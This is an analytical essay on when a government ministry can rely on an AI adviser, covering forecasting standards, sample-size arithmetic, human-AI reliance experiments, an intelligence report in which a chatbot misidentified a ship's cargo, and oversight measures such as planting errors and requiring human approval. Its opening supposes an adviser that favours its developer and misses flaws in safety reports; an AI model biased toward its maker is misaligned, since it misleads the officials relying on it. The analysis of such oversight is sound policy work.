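A ministry that has run all these tests will probably have an adviser with known faults. The adviser might forecast about as well as good human forecasters, favour its developer by a few points and miss some flaws in safety reports. Whether to rely on it depends on the standard the ministry applies. An absolute standard sets a fixed limit, such as no more than one serious mistake per hundred recommendations. A relative standard requires only that the adviser do better than the advice the ministry would otherwise use.

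### The case for each standard

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests how well AI systems predict what a policy would do. Vivalt accepts that randomised trials may remain the best evidence, but decision-makers often don't have one, and in that case AI forecasts "only need to improve on human forecasts". John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, argues more bluntly for adopting AI, saying that the agency should not wait for a "risk-free approach" because there isn't one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

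Ratcliffe is right about that, but an absolute standard doesn't have to demand zero risk. Goldhaber wants developers to write safety cases and public institutions to check them. A safety case is a structured argument that people can trust a system in a particular setting. It has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and pointing out that human advisers are worse isn't enough.

The relative standard is compelling when the ministry has to decide anyway. If officials make a serious mistake 20% of the time and the adviser 15%, ignoring the adviser will cause avoidable mistakes. But the ministry can often choose a policy that depends less on anyone's foresight, such as a short delay that an agency can extend. When both sources of advice are poor, such a policy may be better than acting boldly on the more reliable one.

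The right comparison also changes with the degree of reliance. Before using an adviser as a second opinion, a ministry should ask whether officials do better with it than without it. Before delegating to it, the ministry should ask whether the adviser alone does better than officials who consult it. Suppose that over 100 yes-or-no decisions, officials would be wrong on 30 and the adviser on 25, with both wrong on 12. They would then disagree on 31. If officials investigate each disagreement and settle 70% of them correctly, the total number of mistakes is

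$$12 + 0.3 \times 31 \approx 21$$

The adviser made 25 mistakes and the officials made 30, which is a good reason to consult it. But delegating to it would lead to about four more mistakes than using it as a second opinion. That difference depends on how well officials settle their disagreements with the adviser. If they did no better than a coin toss, they would make about 27 or 28 mistakes, and delegating would be better. To match delegation, they have to settle about 58% of the disagreements correctly.

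### How well people have forecast AI

A relative standard requires knowing how good the human alternative is. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders predicted in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

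| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
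| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd gave the same event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment yet.

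This record makes it harder to choose which human advisers an AI system should have to beat. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, and a ministry that therefore trusted them on AI would have planned for much slower progress than it got. The company leaders' forecasts came closest, but they have the most obvious stake in a waiting period.

The number of misses makes the record look worse than it is, because most of the questions depended on the speed of AI progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older one. Several of his errors therefore had the same cause. An adviser that knew nothing about AI and always answered "sooner than people think" would have beaten nearly everyone, but it would do very badly if progress slowed.

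Todd scored people, so his comparison can't show that AI systems would have done better. It also doesn't cover what a rule such as a waiting period would change.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the ministry gives its adviser and its officials the same forecasting questions. For each question, it subtracts one squared error from the other, and then it averages these paired differences. Chance alone will produce some gap. If $\delta$ is the true difference in Brier scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the number of independent questions needed is about

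$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.15, a difference of 0.02 requires

$$n = 7.84 \times \left(\frac{0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 440$$

The gap between the best language model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench was about 0.02 in October 2025. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 440 questions if the spread in scores is 0.15, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes four times as many, or about 1,760. With the same spread, a contest with 99 questions, like the one Metaculus held in spring 2026, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.04 or more. The ministry can replace the assumed 0.15 with its own figure after the first 50 or so questions.

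These numbers assume that the questions are unrelated. When they come in groups of $m$, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 440 questions about AI came in 44 groups of ten, each group depending on one company or one bill, a correlation of 0.3 within groups would make them equivalent to about 119 independent questions. Vivalt collected 3,068 effects for AI systems to predict, but they came from 39 papers, or about 79 per paper. They would be equivalent to about 350 independent questions if the correlation within papers were 0.1, and to 39 if it were perfect.

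An average score can also hide a rare disaster, so the ministry might count serious failures separately. Suppose the adviser has made 30 recommendations without one. An adviser that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of such a run, so the ministry can barely rule out a failure rate of 10%. The highest rate $p$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$$

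which gives about 9.5%. Each tenfold improvement takes roughly ten times as many cases.

| Recommendations without a serious failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the agency sets a wait for each of six new models a year, it will take five years to collect 30 cases and fifty to collect 300. By then the developer will have replaced the adviser many times. The ministry can also count only the failures it notices, and if a wait was too short, the harm may not appear for years. For decisions this rare, the ministry can't use the record of past decisions to show that an adviser meets an absolute standard as strict as 1%. It would have to argue from tests on other questions, and skill on those may not carry over to these decisions.

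### Do people decide better with the advice?

An accurate adviser can still leave officials no better off if they ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Researchers measure reliance by how far people move towards the advice they receive. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which people moved 65% of the way from their first forecast to that of an "enterprise" AI system, and 55% of the way for either a personal AI or a human expert. These estimates are too uncertain to show that people trusted one source more than another. An official who started at 20% and read an AI forecast of 60% would typically end up around 45%, so even an AI consulted for a second opinion can have more influence than the official's own first forecast.

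When people saw both AI forecasts, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35, the same as when they saw only the enterprise system's forecast, so the second AI mainly reduced the influence of the first. Giving AI advice this much weight is sensible if the advice is at least as good as the official's own judgment.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether such advice improves forecasts. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers to predict the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia a month later. Half could then question ChatGPT, and the other half talked to their peers. ChatGPT's users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while discussion with peers made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. But all the managers predicted the same price, so the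 study tested accuracy on only one question. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the optimistic forecasts would have looked better. The rise in confidence is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the shares did.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but the design couldn't show why the assistance helped.

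A broader answer comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, most of them not about forecasting. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports its results in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
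| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Human-AI pairs usually beat people alone, which supports using AI as a second opinion. But where the AI was the stronger partner, people tended to make its answers worse, as in the Kickstarter tournament. Researchers could score the answers on these tasks, whereas on a strategic question perhaps nobody knows which partner is stronger.

In principle, people could add a lot by correcting only the AI's mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% right and the people, by majority vote, got 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing the correct side would have added almost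 nine points to the model's score. Choosing by how confident each side was added only 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone, a difference of less than one question out of 122. They improved by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when the suggestions were wrong. The participants were members of the public, and a ministry's specialists would presumably catch more of the model's mistakes. But the experiment gives officials little reason to assume that they would correctly settle 58% of their disagreements with a good adviser.

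Training might help people judge when to trust AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target, then read advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and reconsider. It compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. The cadets were less likely to follow an algorithm blindly, and their trust in it better matched its reliability. Their training in military decisions and AI could explain this, but so could the kind of person who goes to West Point. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, so those who did may not be typical.

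People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They also cite earlier research in which people made more errors from trusting a system blindly when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

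Suppose one adviser is wrong 20% of the time and officials catch half of its errors, so 10% of its recommendations do damage. A second adviser is wrong only 5% of the time, but officials no longer check carefully and catch one error in ten, so 4.5% do damage. The second adviser is the better choice, but the officials now contribute almost nothing. If a ministry approved it as a default because people could override it, the ministry has in effect made it a delegate. The ministry could measure how many errors officials catch by planting some in ordinary briefings. If officials catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 90%.

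Advice helps most when its errors differ from the official's own. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what a group already has. Suppose an official's estimates are typically off by 10 points. Averaging them with those of an equally accurate adviser whose errors correlate at 0.9 with the official's reduces the typical error only to 9.7. An adviser that is off by 14 points, but with unrelated errors, reduces it to 8.6:

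$$\frac{\sqrt{10^2 + 14^2}}{2} \approx 8.6$$

A ministry can lose this benefit without noticing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that AI gives many people a single authoritative source to consult in private. If five officials each ask the same chatbot before a meeting, their agreement will look like five independent judgments.

### How intelligence agencies handle AI-written analysis

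In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, then called the operation off when officials realised that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo for the analyst using it. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), citing anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". The Straits Times summarises their findings in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

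The chatbot got a fact wrong, so a forecasting score would not have revealed the problem in advance. An analyst then passed the error on to the military. A later check, made before an irreversible step, prevented the boarding. A ministry can't infer from this case how often such errors occur, because nobody has published the number of AI-assisted reports that were right.

In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that one of more than 300 AI projects in the previous year had produced the agency's first intelligence report written entirely by AI, according to UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026). This is evidence that the agency can produce such a report, but not that the report is accurate. Directive 203 sets no separate test for language models.

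Two articles in the CIA's journal differ in emphasis, and neither represents the agency's views. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, who writes under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's meetings, so someone else has to find out what happened and make sense of it. On that view, leaders have always relied on work they couldn't check, and an agency now has to decide which parts of that work it can safely pass on to a machine.

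*After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, describes a team building an intelligence service around AI. The team lets the system collect and sort material but leaves judgment to analysts, because it doesn't consider a model's account of its own reasoning a reliable record of why the model reached a conclusion. It stores each analyst's judgment as the analyst made it, so it can later calculate a Brier score and trace an error to a particular source or assumption.

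Storing judgments this way is a good idea, but it would work equally well for a model's judgments. Human analysts don't always report their reasoning faithfully either, as the mismatched matrices in the ACH experiment showed. The team admits it has no long track record yet, so its rule that judgment must stay human rests on an argument about accountability, not a comparison of results. Agencies currently offer a ministry useful warnings but no tested threshold to copy.

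### Matching the evidence to the reliance

The table below proposes a standard for each of the four degrees of reliance. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Use of the adviser | What the ministry must show | What would withdraw it | How reversible the decision must be | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | Officials find enough good suggestions to repay the time, and list their own ideas first | Officials stop producing ideas of their own | Any decision, since officials judge each idea | Some evidence, from studies of brainstorming |
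| Second opinion | It matches or beats the usual advisers on several hundred unrelated questions, and officials forecast better with it than without it | The benefit disappears, or a new version often disagrees with the old one | Officials can revisit the decision when new evidence arrives | Evidence for short-range forecasts, argument for everything else |
| Default that people may override | Officials catch most planted errors, and any measured bias is too small to change the decision | Officials miss planted errors, or a serious failure occurs | Officials can undo it before serious harm | Mostly argument, with evidence that people override badly |
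| Delegate | It does better alone than with officials checking it, on the same kind of decision, and an outside body accepts its safety case | A serious failure, an untested new version, or no staff able to take over | Small, frequent decisions that are easy to undo | Argument, because nobody has this evidence for strategic decisions |

A relative standard is enough for the first two rows, where officials still make the decision. The last two also need an absolute limit on the failure rate, because more errors take effect without anyone stopping them. Setting that limit is a value judgment. A government that considers losing control of AI a remote possibility will accept a higher rate than one that considers it likely.

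A mistake in one direction can be easier to reverse than a mistake in the other. If an adviser holds a model back for 20 days too long, an official can still end the wait the next day, having lost 20 days. If it releases the model 20 days too early, the company may already have used it to build the next one. A ministry could therefore let the adviser extend a wait without approval but require a person to approve any shortening. This favours caution, so people who think delay causes deaths will object to it.

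The conditions for withdrawing an adviser also need care. An adviser that truly fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 recommendations, so after a single failure the ministry could move it down one row while officials investigate, rather than dismiss it. That only works if officials can still do the adviser's job, so a ministry that delegates should have them decide some cases without seeing the adviser's answer first.
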